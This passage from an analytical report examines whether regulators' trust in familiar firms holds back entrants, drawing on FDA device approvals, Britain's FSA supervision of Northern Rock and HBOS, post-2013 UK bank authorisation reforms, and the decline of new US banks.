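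The delay seemed to come from uncertainty about what an application in a new category should contain and how reviewers should judge it, rather than from the time reviewers need to understand a new technology. Stern sorted heart devices into eight groups by function, such as stents and pacemakers, each of which contained several of the FDA's official product categories. A device that was first in its official category took longer to be approved even when the FDA had already approved something that worked in much the same way. Having a new technology made no clear difference once Stern accounted for whether the device was first in its category.

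In some cases, the FDA later published guidance that spelled out what it wanted, and approval times for later applicants then fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. For stents that release a drug into the artery, for instance, the average fell from 15.4 months to 8.8. Stern reported the same broad findings in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). The size of the effect is uncertain because the thesis lists only 15 devices submitted after the guidance, compared with 49 before. The fall in approval times fits Black's argument that guidance reduces interpretive risk.

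Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device to shrink enlarged hearts, shows what that risk can cost. According to an account Stern cites, the company believed in 2002 that it was close to approval, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million. Stern also found that firms with little money were less likely to be first in a new category of heart device. Their share of first entrants was 25% to 52% lower than their share of later entrants.

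This is good evidence that unclear requirements discourage smaller firms from going first. It is weaker evidence about trust, because even a firm the FDA knew well could face a delay in a new category. Stern also did not show whether published guidance helped unfamiliar firms more than familiar ones.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) comes closer to testing whether approval requirements keep out safe entrants. It compares device types for which the FDA had eased its requirements with those for which it had not. Easing the requirements led to more and better new technologies, especially from smaller and less experienced firms. More firms entered the market, and the prices of medical procedures fell. Severe adverse events did not increase, and for mature technologies they declined.

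These results support the premise that regulatory burdens can hold back entrants without making products safer. But easing the requirements also made applications cheaper, so the results do not show how much of the original burden came from reviewers' unfamiliarity with the firms. The safety figures also combine entrants' and incumbents' devices, so they may hide differences between the two groups.

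### How far drug review resembles principles-based supervision

Drug reviewers apply a broad standard. They must decide whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and they can ask for more studies if unsure. When Carpenter wrote, the FDA declared a drug "not approvable" rather than formally rejecting it, and the company could return with more evidence. Reviewers therefore had much the same freedom as a supervisor who decides whether a bank's resources are "adequate".

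The evidence in drug applications is much more standard than in device applications, however. A drug company usually has to run three phases of clinical trials, often comparing the drug with a placebo, and the FDA specifies in detail what the application must contain. A device company can rely on trials with only partial controls, and the FDA often cannot say in advance which tests will be enough. Device review is therefore closer to principles-based regulation, at least until the FDA publishes guidance.

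The better the evidence, the less a supervisor's beliefs about a firm affect the decision. In the worked example of the two AI developers, halving the random error in each test would cut the number of tests needed to three for the unknown firm and two for the known firm. Doubling the error would raise the numbers to 40 and 19. If familiarity speeds up approval even in drug review, which has large controlled trials, it could have a larger effect where a supervisor has only a firm's own documents and a few interviews.

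The effect may also be smaller outside drug regulation. In Carpenter's model, the regulator waits because it cannot undo an approval without lasting damage to its reputation. A financial supervisor can still monitor a firm, demand changes and restrict its business after letting it proceed, so the supervisor gains less by waiting. The model fits a decision to license a new bank, or to allow the release of an AI model whose weights anyone can download, better than it fits routine supervision. There, a trusted firm's advantage is more likely to be fewer inspections or lower requirements, which the drug studies did not measure.

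### Certifying the firm instead of the product

The FDA came closer to relying openly on trust in its Software Precertification pilot, announced in 2017. Companies update medical software far more often than they redesign a pacemaker, so the agency wanted a faster way to oversee software. It proposed assessing a company's culture and working practices against five broad principles, including patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity. A certified company could then release some lower-risk software without prior review and get quicker reviews of other products, but it would have to keep monitoring how its software performed in use.

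More than 100 companies expressed interest, and the FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. Roche and Johnson & Johnson had dealt with the agency for decades. Apple and Samsung were huge but had little history of making medical devices, Pear and Phosphorus were start-ups, and Tidepool was a small non-profit. The FDA evidently did not intend to certify only firms it already knew, but its working plan included a higher level of certification for companies with a proven record in health products.

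The pilot ended in September 2022. The FDA concluded that it could not implement the scheme under existing law and would need new powers from Congress. It also had few devices to try the approach on, because participation was voluntary and products still had to go through the existing approval routes. As a result, the pilot could not show whether certified firms would make safer software, or whether newcomers would find certification easier to get than approval for each product.

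## What Britain's Financial Services Authority gave trusted firms before 2008

The FDA's pilot ended before anyone could see how certified companies would use their freedom. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) made a similar offer to a whole industry. In April 2007 it told banks, insurers and brokers that those it judged well run and open could expect lighter regulation. Some large banks were already getting much of what the FSA promised, and two of them, Northern Rock and HBOS, had failed by October 2008.

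### How the FSA divided its attention

By 2007 the FSA regulated nearly 30,000 firms with about 2,800 staff, according to *A review under section 12 of the Financial Services and Markets Act* by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The FSA's 11 principles required firms, among other things, to maintain adequate financial resources, treat customers fairly, have adequate risk management systems and deal with their regulators "in an open and cooperative way". An 8,000-page handbook of rules and guidance accompanied the principles, and the FSA wanted to shorten it. Compliance Week reported that the FSA would reassess 80% of the rules by the end of 2008, though European law required it to keep some.

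The FSA oversaw more than ten firms for every employee, so it could not watch them all closely. It used a risk-scoring system called ARROW to decide where to look. InsureReinsure, an insurance website, described ARROW as the FSA's framework for identifying risks to its objectives. Supervisors scored a firm on how much harm its failure could do (impact) and how likely something was to go wrong (probability). Impact depended mainly on the firm's size, while probability depended much more on judgement, including of the firm's managers and internal controls.

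Supervisors normally did a full risk assessment of a high-impact firm every few years. They then drew up a risk mitigation programme, which listed problems and what the firm had to do about them. Between assessments, they held what the FSA called "close and continuous" meetings with the firm.

A large bank scored high on impact because of its size, which meant more attention from supervisors. If they thought well of its managers, its other score could reduce that attention somewhat. A small firm scored low on impact whatever anyone thought of its managers, and usually had no supervisor of its own to form an opinion.

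The National Audit Office found that the 1,000 largest firms, about one in 30, had dedicated supervisors. The FSA dealt with the others mainly through the returns they filed, a contact centre and "thematic" visits, in which staff looked at one topic across several firms. The National Audit Office thought that principles worked best when the regulator had a relationship with the firm, and that the FSA could not have one with thousands of small firms. It also saw a risk that less senior staff would handle the small firms.

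The review was favourable overall, but it found that the FSA could not tell from its records what it cost to supervise a particular firm. The National Audit Office advised the FSA to check regularly whether the resources it spent on each firm matched its own assessment of the risk. Without this check, a large bank could get very little supervision for a long time before anyone senior noticed.

### The regulatory dividend

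The FSA called its reward for well-run firms a "regulatory dividend". A firm could qualify if it had good management and controls and engaged "positively and openly" with the FSA. According to the FSA's paper, quoted in *FSA to reward good "principles-based" practice*, the reward might be a lower capital requirement, less frequent risk assessments, more reliance on the firm's senior managers or a less intensive risk mitigation programme.

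A lower capital requirement is worth a lot to a bank. Capital, the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses, comes mostly from shareholders. A bank that must hold £8 of capital for every £100 it lends, instead of £10, can lend a quarter more with the same capital or pay some of the difference to shareholders. The other rewards save managers' time and make a supervisor less likely to find a problem and order an expensive remedy.

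The dividend was open to new firms as well as old ones. But the FSA had to know a firm fairly well to judge its management, and most firms had no supervisor of their own. Firms that dealt mainly with the contact centre also had few individual assessments for the FSA to reduce. The dividend was therefore most useful to firms that already had their own supervisors.

The FSA's paper also promised that the regulator would not act against a firm that had reasonably followed the FSA's published material or an individual exchange, such as a letter from a supervisor. This promise may have mattered as much. It reduced every firm's risk of being punished for misreading the principles, but a firm with its own supervisor could more easily ask for a letter about its particular case. Other firms had to work from a great deal of general material. Rachel Kent, a partner at the law firm Lovells, complained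 to Compliance Week that the Treating Customers Fairly programme had produced reams of papers and speeches, and asked, "Are we now regulated by speeches?" Kent expected many firms to write their own internal rulebooks and doubted that smaller organisations would manage the work.

The FSA accepted that small firms would find the change hardest. It promised more resources for the contact centre, starting with a pilot project later in 2007.

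### What small firms said

The Financial Services Practitioner Panel, a statutory body of senior industry figures, surveyed regulated firms every two years. In the Panel's *Fourth Survey of the FSA's Regulatory Performance* (2006), most smaller firms said the FSA had not properly explained its principles-based approach. Forty percent of invited firms took part. Across firms of all sizes, three-quarters supported the idea, but 55% had doubts about how the FSA would apply it.

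Since the previous survey in 2004, the largest financial groups had become more positive about their relationship with the FSA. A panel member compared it to an old marriage in which each side had learned to tolerate the other's habits. Small retail firms, which had no relationship manager, had become less happy. The share giving the FSA a low satisfaction score rose from 13% to 18%, and some said they were thinking of leaving the industry. Sixty per cent of small retail firms strongly agreed that regulation was too great a burden, compared with 46% of the major retail groups.

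John Tiner, the FSA's chief executive, had another explanation for part of the discontent. Mondo Visione, a financial markets news service, quoted him as saying that retail markets needed more intervention than wholesale ones, so retail firms were bound to be less content. This does not explain why small retail firms were unhappier than large ones, although economies of scale might. The familiarity explanation is also incomplete, because small wholesale firms dealt with the contact centre too, yet their opinion of the FSA had hardly changed since 2004.

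The Smaller Businesses Practitioner Panel thought the FSA directed too many of its resources at large firms. It mainly wanted more contact with the regulator. It asked for FSA staff to telephone small firms more often, and worried that some of these firms thought they were "under the FSA's radar". It also asked for someone with small-firm expertise on the FSA's board. These requests suggest that small firms valued access to supervisors, even though supervision takes up their time.

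The FSA had made some progress with smaller firms. In the 2006 survey, 54% of smaller firms agreed that it had treated them better since 2004, and 72% of small retail firms welcomed the division it had set up for them. The chairman of the Smaller Businesses Practitioner Panel expected the very smallest firms to find the move to principles relatively straightforward, according to the panel's April 2007 statement, *The SBPP welcomes FSA paper*.

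Professional Adviser reported that, in the Financial Services Practitioner Panel's next survey, firms understood how principles-based regulation worked in practice less well than in 2006. MPA's *Strong regulation is essential but a burden* reported that 44% of firms with fewer than 20 full-time staff strongly agreed that regulation was too great a burden, compared with 27% of larger firms. But small firms were happier with the contact centre's guidance, and the gap in satisfaction between them and firms with relationship managers showed signs of closing. Better access may have helped small firms even while the principles remained unclear.

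### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a former building society and Britain's fifth-largest mortgage bank. Its lending had grown significantly for eight years, according to the European Commission, which examined the state aid the bank later received. Its balance sheet reached £113.5 billion in June 2007, up from £101 billion six months earlier. With only 77 branches, it relied heavily on wholesale funding, which comes from financial institutions and investors rather than ordinary savers. If those lenders lost confidence, Northern Rock could run out of cash even while its borrowers kept paying their mortgages.

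The FSA classed Northern Rock as a high-impact firm, but in February 2006 an FSA panel lengthened the gap between the bank's full risk assessments from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. One of the few issues the panel marked for continuing attention was the finance director's approaching retirement. The supervisors' papers for the panel met the FSA's requirements, which did not include any serious financial analysis. Such analysis could have shown the panel how Northern Rock's growth targets, thin profit margins and wholesale funding compared with those of other banks.

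Moore (2008), in *The blame game*, reported from the FSA's internal audit that Northern Rock was the only high-impact firm without a risk mitigation programme. Its supervisors held eight close and continuous meetings with it between January 2005 and 9 August 2007. Five took place on one day, and two were telephone calls.

| Period | Supervisors responsible for Northern Rock | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
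| 2005 | A department that mainly handled insurers | 0 |
| 2006 | The same department until June, then a team whose only other firm was an insurance group | 1 |
| January to 9 August 2007 | The second team until February, then a team that also supervised other banks | 7 |

Moore reports that the five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings over the same part of 2007. According to the CFO, none of the three heads of department responsible for Northern Rock during the period under review met its senior management.

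In 2007 the FSA also gave Northern Rock a more valuable concession. On 29 June it approved the bank's application to use its own risk-rating systems to calculate how much capital it needed, according to the bank's interim results of 25 July, quoted by the blog notasheepmaybeagoat (2007). The bank said the benefits of this change allowed it to raise its interim dividend by 30%. According to a report in *The Times*, summarised by Property Week, Northern Rock had breached capital rules six months before its collapse but kept its light-touch treatment.

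The approval is weaker evidence of trust than the longer gap between assessments, because Northern Rock had to apply for it and submit its systems for review. The approval did bring a clear financial benefit, and only weeks before the bank ran short of cash, it announced that it would pass part of that benefit on to shareholders. More capital might not have saved the bank, however, because its immediate problem was the cash shortage.

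After wholesale lenders pulled back in August 2007, Northern Rock had to ask the Bank of England for support. On Friday 14 September, customers queued outside its branches. Its website collapsed and its phone lines were reportedly jammed, according to the *Fifth Report* that the House of Commons Treasury Committee published in January 2008. This was the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times, and it stopped only after the government guaranteed deposits. The committee blamed the directors first, for pursuing a "reckless business model", but also concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty" to stop Northern Rock from endangering the financial system.

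The FSA's internal auditors identified four failings in its supervision of the bank, which the FSA announced in March 2008:

1. Supervisors did not engage enough with Northern Rock and, in particular, did not press its managers on how changing markets exposed the weakness in its business model.
2. The supervisors' own managers did not adequately check the quality and rigour of their work.
3. Too few staff worked directly on the bank.
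4. The FSA did not make proper use of the information it had about the bank's risks.

These failings look as much like neglect as like trust. The FSA gave Northern Rock more time between assessments and no risk mitigation programme, which implied a favourable view of the bank, but its supervisors had not met it often enough to have good grounds for that view. In Carpenter's model, the regulator stops collecting evidence sooner on firms it already knows well. The FSA instead cut back on evidence about a bank it hardly knew, and held far more meetings with the largest banks, which it knew better.

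### HBOS

The supervisors' trust is much easier to see at HBOS, which was formed in 2001 when Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged. The bank failed in October 2008 and needed a large amount of public money. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which took over the FSA's work in 2013, investigated why. Their report, *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), draws on the bank's records, the FSA's files and interviews with the people involved.

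The FSA spotted many of the dangers at HBOS early, including risky commercial property loans, heavy reliance on wholesale funding and controls too weak for the bank's rapid expansion abroad. In 2004 it commissioned the accountants PwC to report on the bank's risk management.

From late 2005, however, HBOS's supervisors believed that its controls were good overall and that it had an "open and cooperative" relationship with the FSA, generally better than most of its peers had. The words "open and cooperative" closely match the FSA's principle on how firms should deal with regulators, and openness was also one of the conditions for the later regulatory dividend. HBOS had therefore met the FSA's test of a good firm while its lending was becoming more dangerous.

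In late 2005 the division responsible for large retail groups also told its supervisors to concentrate on the greatest risks to the FSA's objectives, so they removed several issues from HBOS's risk mitigation programme. They kept discussing these issues with HBOS, but the FCA and PRA found that the bank's progress in fixing them seemed to slow. The supervisors increasingly relied on HBOS's managers to confirm that they had solved a problem, and did little testing of their own. HBOS was getting two of the four rewards, more reliance on managers and a lighter mitigation programme, more than a year before the FSA announced them.

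The FCA and PRA concluded that the FSA's overall approach was too trusting of firms' managers and did not challenge them enough. They thought a more sceptical team might have considered limiting HBOS's growth and questioned how far it could rely on the bank's controls. It might also have asked whether the corporate division's trouble preparing for new capital rules pointed to wider failings in risk management.

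The FSA team supervising HBOS had unusually high turnover, including three changes of manager, which made it harder to notice patterns in the bank's behaviour. The FCA and PRA believed that a more experienced and stable team might have been more sceptical. This complicates the idea that familiarity helps incumbents. Knowing a firm for a long time can make a supervisor surer that it is safe, but it can also reveal that the firm keeps promising the same improvements.

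HBOS's chief executive, James Crosby, also sat on the FSA's board for much of the period, a connection that no small firm could match. The FCA and PRA found no evidence that he had exercised undue influence over decisions about HBOS.

### Did the benefits keep entrants out?

Both cases support the premise that firms benefit materially when a supervisor thinks well of them, and both show that the supervisor can be wrong. They do not show that these benefits held back safe entrants.

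Northern Rock is an awkward example of entrenchment because it was a challenger that had grown quickly by taking business from larger mortgage lenders. The FSA did little to stop it, though it would have had good reason to if it had been protecting the biggest banks from competition. The light supervision may still have hurt other lenders, since a cautious newcomer would have struggled to match a rival growing quickly on risky funding. But no study of either bank measured how many customers such competitors lost.

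The difference between the 1,000 largest firms and the rest is also poor evidence about entry. Most of the small firms were brokers and advisers, and a local insurance broker does not compete with HBOS. Showing entrenchment would require comparing firms in the same market, such as a new mortgage lender and an established one with similar loans. The numbers of new banks and failed applications would also help. The Smaller Businesses Practitioner Panel raised concerns about barriers to new entrants and urged the FSA to find out more, but its report gave no figures.

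Northern Rock and HBOS were both large, profitable and growing, and HBOS's reported results impressed investors until early 2007. The benefits were not a reward simply for being small, new or old. A small bank with an equally good record might have earned the same trust from its supervisors, but neither investigation examined one.

### Principles, staffing or politics

People often blamed principles-based regulation for the failures of 2007 and 2008. Black points out that the crisis also damaged the reputations of risk-based regulation, reliance on firms' internal controls and reliance on markets to discipline firms. The FSA used all these approaches together, and any one of them could have led it to treat Northern Rock and HBOS as it did.

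The timing suggests that the FSA's move towards principles did not cause its leniency. The FSA published its plans in April 2007, after it had lengthened Northern Rock's review cycle and shortened HBOS's list of problems. Its 11 principles were older, but they did not require leniency, and the duty to maintain adequate financial resources would have given supervisors a reason to challenge either bank. The supervisors' reliance on HBOS's own managers is part of what Black calls substantive principles-based regulation, but a regulator with a long rulebook could rely on managers too, and the FSA's rulebook had 8,000 pages.

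Weak rules also played a part. The FCA and PRA noted that international standards for bank capital were inadequate and that there were none for liquidity, a bank's ability to meet its immediate need for cash. A fixed numerical minimum for liquidity might have limited Northern Rock's dependence on wholesale funding, whatever its supervisors thought of its managers. The capital rules, however, were highly detailed, and the FSA let Northern Rock use its own risk ratings under them. Detailed rules can therefore leave room for a supervisor's trust if they allow exceptions for approved firms.

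The shortage of staff explains much of the difference between large and small firms, and some of the leniency towards HBOS, since the FSA cut the list of problems partly to save supervisors' time. The move to principles added to the pressure, because HBOS's supervisors put Treating Customers Fairly and the new capital rules ahead of basic questions about the bank's safety. The division supervising Northern Rock was busy with takeovers involving Abbey, Barclays and RBS. But ARROW, the FSA's system for allocating staff, should have directed more of them to a high-impact bank. Northern Rock had so few meetings partly because the FSA did not follow that system.

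Political pressure explains the FSA's general leniency better than it explains why the FSA favoured particular banks. According to the FCA and PRA, politicians wanted a "light touch" and told the FSA to keep Britain's competitive position in mind. The two regulators thought the FSA's leaders would probably have faced extensive complaints if they had proposed higher capital requirements or limits on growth before the crisis. In conclusions reprinted in Finextra's *MPs say FCA should lose enforcement powers after Hbos failures*, MPs on a later Treasury Committee accepted that this pressure might have existed but said it did little to justify the severe flaws in HBOS's supervision. They also considered detailed rules "no substitute for high-quality supervision".

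In 2008 the FSA insisted that Northern Rock was an extreme case and did not reflect how it generally supervised high-impact firms. Its board reaffirmed its support for principles, and its managers promised a minimum number of staff for each high-impact firm, more contact between senior officials and banks, and a group of specialists to review supervisors' work. Seven years later, after reviewing HBOS's files, the FCA and PRA concluded that the main fault was the FSA's supervisory approach itself. Their account is more convincing because HBOS had a regular supervisory team, with roughly the staffing the FSA considered normal for such a bank, and that team still relied too much on what the bank's managers told it.

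## New banks and the authorisation decision since 2008

Authorisation decisions are better evidence about firms trying to enter the market than the failures of Northern Rock and HBOS, which reveal little because both were already regulated banks. A company cannot open as a bank in Britain until regulators judge it ready. In 2013, regulators made authorisation easier to obtain but kept their discretion.

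### What a new bank has to show

The PRA, part of the Bank of England, decides whether to authorise a new bank, but the FCA has to agree. Each regulator has its own "threshold conditions", which a bank must meet when it opens and at all times afterwards. In 2014 the PRA's conditions covered legal status, the location of offices, prudent conduct of the business, suitability and effective supervision. The FCA's list also included the bank's business model and its non-financial resources, such as staff and systems.

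Checking a company's legal status takes little judgement, but assessing most of the other conditions takes a lot. To decide whether a bank is suitable, the regulators must judge its managers' honesty and competence. To decide whether its business model is viable, the PRA asks how the bank will make money, what risks it will take and how it will fund itself, and compares its plans with those of similar banks. The PRA must also be able to get a clear view of the bank's risks with reasonable effort. An unusual business is harder to assess, so the conditions can count against an unfamiliar idea even if supervisors think well of the people behind it.

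A new bank has to submit a business plan, details of its owners and directors, a system for managing risk, and its own estimates of the capital and cash it will need. It also has to explain how it could close without damaging the wider financial system. Much of this is forecast, whereas an established bank has years of accounts. The directors' careers are the main record supervisors can examine, which probably helps teams that have already run banks.

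### The cost of being new

The Financial Services Authority's *A review of requirements for firms entering into or expanding* (2013), which it carried out with the Bank of England at the Treasury's request, acknowledges that the FSA had been adding to start-ups' capital and liquidity requirements because their future was uncertain. The additions often left start-ups with higher requirements than existing banks. In Carpenter's model, an unfamiliar firm waits longer for approval. The review is direct evidence that a new British bank also had to raise more money because it lacked a record.

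Before 2013 the FSA authorised a new bank only when it had all its capital, trained staff and fully tested computer systems. Investors were reluctant to pay for these before they knew the FSA would authorise the bank. Between 2006 and 2012 authorisation took an average of 11 months from application, and longer for firms that withdrew and started again.

The FSA refused no bank applications from 2006 to 2012, but refusals alone don't show how many applications failed, because applicants preferred withdrawing to being turned down. Some also withdrew because they could not be ready before the legal deadline for a decision. From 2006 to 2008, 23 new applications succeeded and applicants withdrew two. From 2009 to 2012, 16 succeeded and applicants withdrew 17, though they resubmitted some of these later. The FSA attributed the change to closer scrutiny, tougher requirements and the difficulty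 of showing that a business model was viable when many established banks were struggling.

The review team spoke to recently authorised banks, prospective banks and compliance consultants, who complained about capital, liquidity and the uncertainty of the authorisation process. None of them named the FSA's broad principles, or its largely principles-based conduct rules, as a barrier to entry. Firms may have been reluctant to criticise their own regulator's principles, although they did criticise its process. Applicants still faced interpretive risk during authorisation, because they often misjudged what the forms required or how much detail to give, and each misjudgement led to more correspondence and delay.

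### What changed in 2013

The PRA and FCA put the review's recommendations into practice from April 2013. They stopped adding to a bank's capital and liquidity requirements simply because it was new. Under the incoming international rules, a new bank could start with core capital worth 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, adjusted for risk), while major existing banks would need 7% to 9.5%. The new bank would usually have three to five years to catch up.

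The regulators also cut the minimum capital a small bank needed at the outset, which had been €5 million plus a buffer. The Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority's *A review of requirements for firms entering into or expanding* (2014), a progress report on the first year, gives the new minimum as €1 million or £1 million, whichever was higher, plus a buffer.

"Mobilisation" addressed the problem of raising money before authorisation. A firm could apply once it had complete business, capital and liquidity plans and had its key leaders in place. If the regulators were satisfied, they authorised it but restricted the deposits it could take. It then had up to 12 months to raise the rest of its capital, hire staff and finish its systems. If it was not ready by then, the regulators could allow a little more time or remove its authorisation.

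Regulators also gave applicants more help before they applied. In the year to March 2014, they held 47 meetings with more than 25 potential applicants, almost as many as the FSA had held in the three years from 2010 to 2012. The 47 meetings included "challenge sessions", in which specialists criticised a draft plan while the firm could still change it. In 2016, according to the Bank of England's *How banks are authorised in the UK*, the PRA and FCA set up the New Bank Start-up Unit. The FCA's *New Bank Start-up Unit launched by the financial regulators* said that new banks would get a helpline, seminars and access to supervisors.

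The PRA also planned, where practicable, to keep the supervisors who handled a bank's application with it for at least its first few years. A small new bank would therefore have officials who knew it, unlike most small firms under the FSA.

These changes reflected a different attitude to failure. The PRA said that it would not try to prevent every bank from failing, provided a failed bank could close in an orderly way. This made a mistaken approval less harmful, so the PRA had less reason to wait than the regulator in Carpenter's model. Mobilisation had a similar effect, because the PRA could watch a bank while it was small before letting it grow.

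### How many new banks followed

The number of authorisations per year did not rise, although the mix changed a great deal. The FSA authorised 39 banks from 2006 to 2012, and the Bank of England's *New banks authorised since 2013* (2026) lists 69 between April 2013 and 1 November 2026.

| | 2006–2012 | April 2013–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British banks | 8 (1.1 a year) | 40 (2.9 a year) |
| Subsidiaries and branches of overseas groups | 31 (4.4 a year) | 29 (2.1 a year) |
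| Total | 39 (5.6 a year) | 69 (5.1 a year) |

The annual number of new British banks rose about two and a half times. The new banks include Atom, Starling and Monzo, which serve customers mainly through apps, and OakNorth, which lends to businesses. The increase was not immediate. In the first year, the PRA authorised five banks, four of which belonged to overseas groups.

These counts are only a rough measure of entry. The two lists may classify banks slightly differently, and some of the "new" banks were not really newcomers. The later list includes Handelsbanken's British subsidiary, although the Swedish group already had a British branch network, and HSBC Innovation Bank, which carries the name of one of Britain's largest banks.

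### Did the old process keep out safe banks?

The rise in British entrants gives some support to the fifth premise, that incumbents' advantage in being trusted holds back newcomers that are just as safe. Regulators removed several disadvantages of being unknown, and more unknown firms came forward. Mobilisation seems to have mattered, since three of the first five banks used it.

Some of the increase would probably have happened without the reforms. At the same time, cheaper technology made it possible to start a bank without branches, and large banks cut their lending to small businesses, which left customers for newcomers to win. The period before the reforms also included the worst of the financial crisis.

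The figures also do not show that the additional banks were as safe as established ones. The PRA had decided to tolerate more failures among small banks, so it may have admitted riskier firms as well as safe ones that the FSA's process had discouraged. Twelve of the 40 new British banks no longer had PRA authorisation in November 2026, but some of these may have merged or given up their licences rather than failed. A proper test would compare the losses that new banks and established banks of similar size caused to depositors and the deposit insurance scheme.

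The reforms are harder to reconcile with the sixth premise, that workable rules would entrench incumbents less. The old additions to capital and liquidity requirements worked more like a rule, because they applied to new banks whatever their merits. The PRA replaced them with case-by-case judgement and kept the power to demand more capital from any bank that worried it. In this case, more discretion came with easier entry. The fixed rule had applied the regulator's doubts about unfamiliar firms more consistently than an individual supervisor might have.

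### Getting in and growing

Far fewer of the new banks had become serious rivals to the incumbents. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Retail banking market investigation* (2016) found that, leaving aside mergers and acquisitions, the larger banks' combined market share had fallen only slightly, so any new bank is unlikely to have gained a substantial share by then. Metro Bank, licensed in 2010, was the first new high-street bank in more than a century, but it was still among the smaller banks. Santander had become one of the five largest banks in Great Britain since entering these markets in 2004, but it did so by buying Abbey National and then two other established lenders.

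The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, no longer considered authorisation a barrier to entry. It credited the reformed process, and mobilisation in particular. It reached the same conclusion about the cost of computer systems and access to branches, which had long been suspected of being barriers.

The main obstacle it found was that customers rarely moved. Most people with a personal current account did not respond to better prices or service elsewhere, so a new bank had to spend heavily to win each customer. Small firms tended to open a business account at the owner's personal bank and then borrow from it too. Incumbents could spread their costs over millions of customers and fund loans with those customers' cheap deposits. The largest banks could also borrow more cheaply because investors expected the government to rescue them.

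Incumbent banks had an advantage in lending to small businesses, much like the one a firm gets from being familiar to its supervisor. A business's own bank could see its payments and financial history, so it could judge the risk of a loan better than a rival could. This advantage, which the CMA concluded was a barrier to entry and expansion in that market, would have remained even if the regulator had been unbiased.

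The CMA's inquiry group was divided over a separate concern, capital rules that favoured many established mortgage lenders. But the findings on customers alone show that a stable group of large banks is weak evidence of regulatory favouritism. Entrenchment, as defined here, requires a regulatory advantage, and much of the big banks' advantage came from their customers. The investigation came too early to show how far Monzo, Starling and later entrants could overcome that advantage.

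### The disappearance of new American banks

Entry fell much more in the United States. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, counted an average of 185 new banks a year from 1960 to 2006, and fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024.

Regulation was an obvious possible cause of the fall in new banks. In 2009 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, extended its period of stricter supervision for new banks from three years to seven. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a large package of financial reforms. An article in The Washington Times (2015) blamed federal rules for "unreasonable barriers" and pointed out that the FDIC had approved only two applications for new banks since 2009, compared with an average of 159 a year from 2000 to 2007.

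But interest rates had also fallen almost to zero. A new bank has no older loans still earning higher rates, so low rates hurt it more than they hurt an established bank. Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, tried to separate the two explanations with a model of entry into each American county. The model predicted 136 new banks for 2006. The prediction fell to 34 with the weaker economy and lower interest rates of 2013, even without any effect from changes after the crisis. At least 75% of the decline would therefore have happened without new regulation.

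The effect of regulation was much harder to estimate. When Adams and Gramlich kept the healthy economy of 2006 but included everything else that changed from 2010, their model predicted only nine new banks, a fall of 94%. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because either set of changes could have deterred the same founder. The other changes also included investors' new fear of risk and any unusual effects of near-zero interest rates, so regulation alone could have caused anything from none of the decline to more than 90% of it. Established banks also cut back sharply on opening branches in new areas, which is some evidence against blaming rules aimed only at new banks.

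Later events weaken both explanations. The FDIC shortened the period of stricter supervision for new banks back to three years in 2016, and the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate above 5% in 2023, yet only nine new banks opened that year. Jones and colleagues concluded that technology was the main cause, because online banking lets large banks serve distant customers cheaply and leaves fewer places where a new local bank can make money. They estimated that substantial cuts in both regulation and the capital needed to open a bank would add only about five to 13 banks a year.

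Their estimates depend on crude measures. They measured the burden of bank regulation by the number of pages in the *Federal Register*, which publishes federal rules for the whole economy. They measured technology by total private investment in computing, which might partly reflect other long-term trends. Still, a separate measure of how many customers used digital banking was also associated with fewer new banks.

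Jones, Myers and Wilkinson's earlier study, *Considering Bank Age and Performance for De Novo Status*, bears more directly on whether supervisors treated safe newcomers too strictly. The economists used financial results from 1995 to 2018 to find out when new banks started to resemble established ones. Most did so after about three years, though some took longer. This suggests that the FDIC's seven-year period kept many banks under special supervision after their finances had stopped looking unusual. The FDIC's reason for the period was that banks less than eight years old had failed at a high rate after the crisis. But entry stayed low after the FDIC dropped the seven-year period, so it was probably not the main thing keeping founders away.

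Britain's experience also suggests that low interest rates alone do not stop entry, since Atom and OakNorth both received authorisation in 2015, when British rates were very low. The comparison with the United States is limited because Britain had so few new banks to begin with. The American total had included many small local banks, partly because some states used to restrict each bank to a single office.

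Bank entry in the United States has recently picked up a little. *A New Orleans bank opens its doors as de novo pace quickens* (Reosti, 2026) reported in mid-September that the year's seventh new bank had opened and two more would follow within months. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which licenses national banks, was receiving more than two applications a month, according to *OCC Receives 40 New Bank Applications in 18 Months* (PYMNTS, 2026). The FDIC has adopted a process similar to mobilisation, in which it gives a provisional decision within 120 days and founders then have a year to organise the bank (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC introduces contingent approval for de novo applicants*). However, *De novo applications are up, but the tide isn't turning back* (Sanneh, 2026) cited research suggesting that even sharp deregulation would not return applications to their pre-crisis level.

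## Banks' own risk models and the capital advantage they bring

In 2013 British regulators stopped requiring banks to hold extra capital just for being new. But a new mortgage lender could still need several times as much capital as an established bank for the same loan, the concern that divided the CMA's inquiry group in 2016. The difference comes from how banks measure a loan's risk. Any bank can use fixed figures from the rulebook, but it can use its own estimates, which are usually much lower for safe mortgages, only if the PRA approves its statistical models.

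### Fixed and modelled weights

A bank's minimum capital is 8% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe loans count for less than risky ones. A £100,000 mortgage with a risk weight of 35% counts as £35,000, so it needs £2,800 of capital.

New and small banks typically use the standardised approach, under which the regulator fixes the risk weights. A CMA working paper (2015) gave the weight as 35% for loans of up to 80% of a property's value, and that weight applies until the end of 2026.

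Large banks mostly use the internal-ratings-based approach. The bank estimates the probability of default (*PD*), which is the chance that a borrower will stop paying within a year, and the loss given default (*LGD*), which is the share of the loan it would then lose after selling the home. It puts both into a formula from the Basel standards, the international rules on bank capital. For mortgages, the capital needed per pound lent is

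*K* = *LGD* × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(*PD*) + √0.15 × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √0.85) − *PD*]

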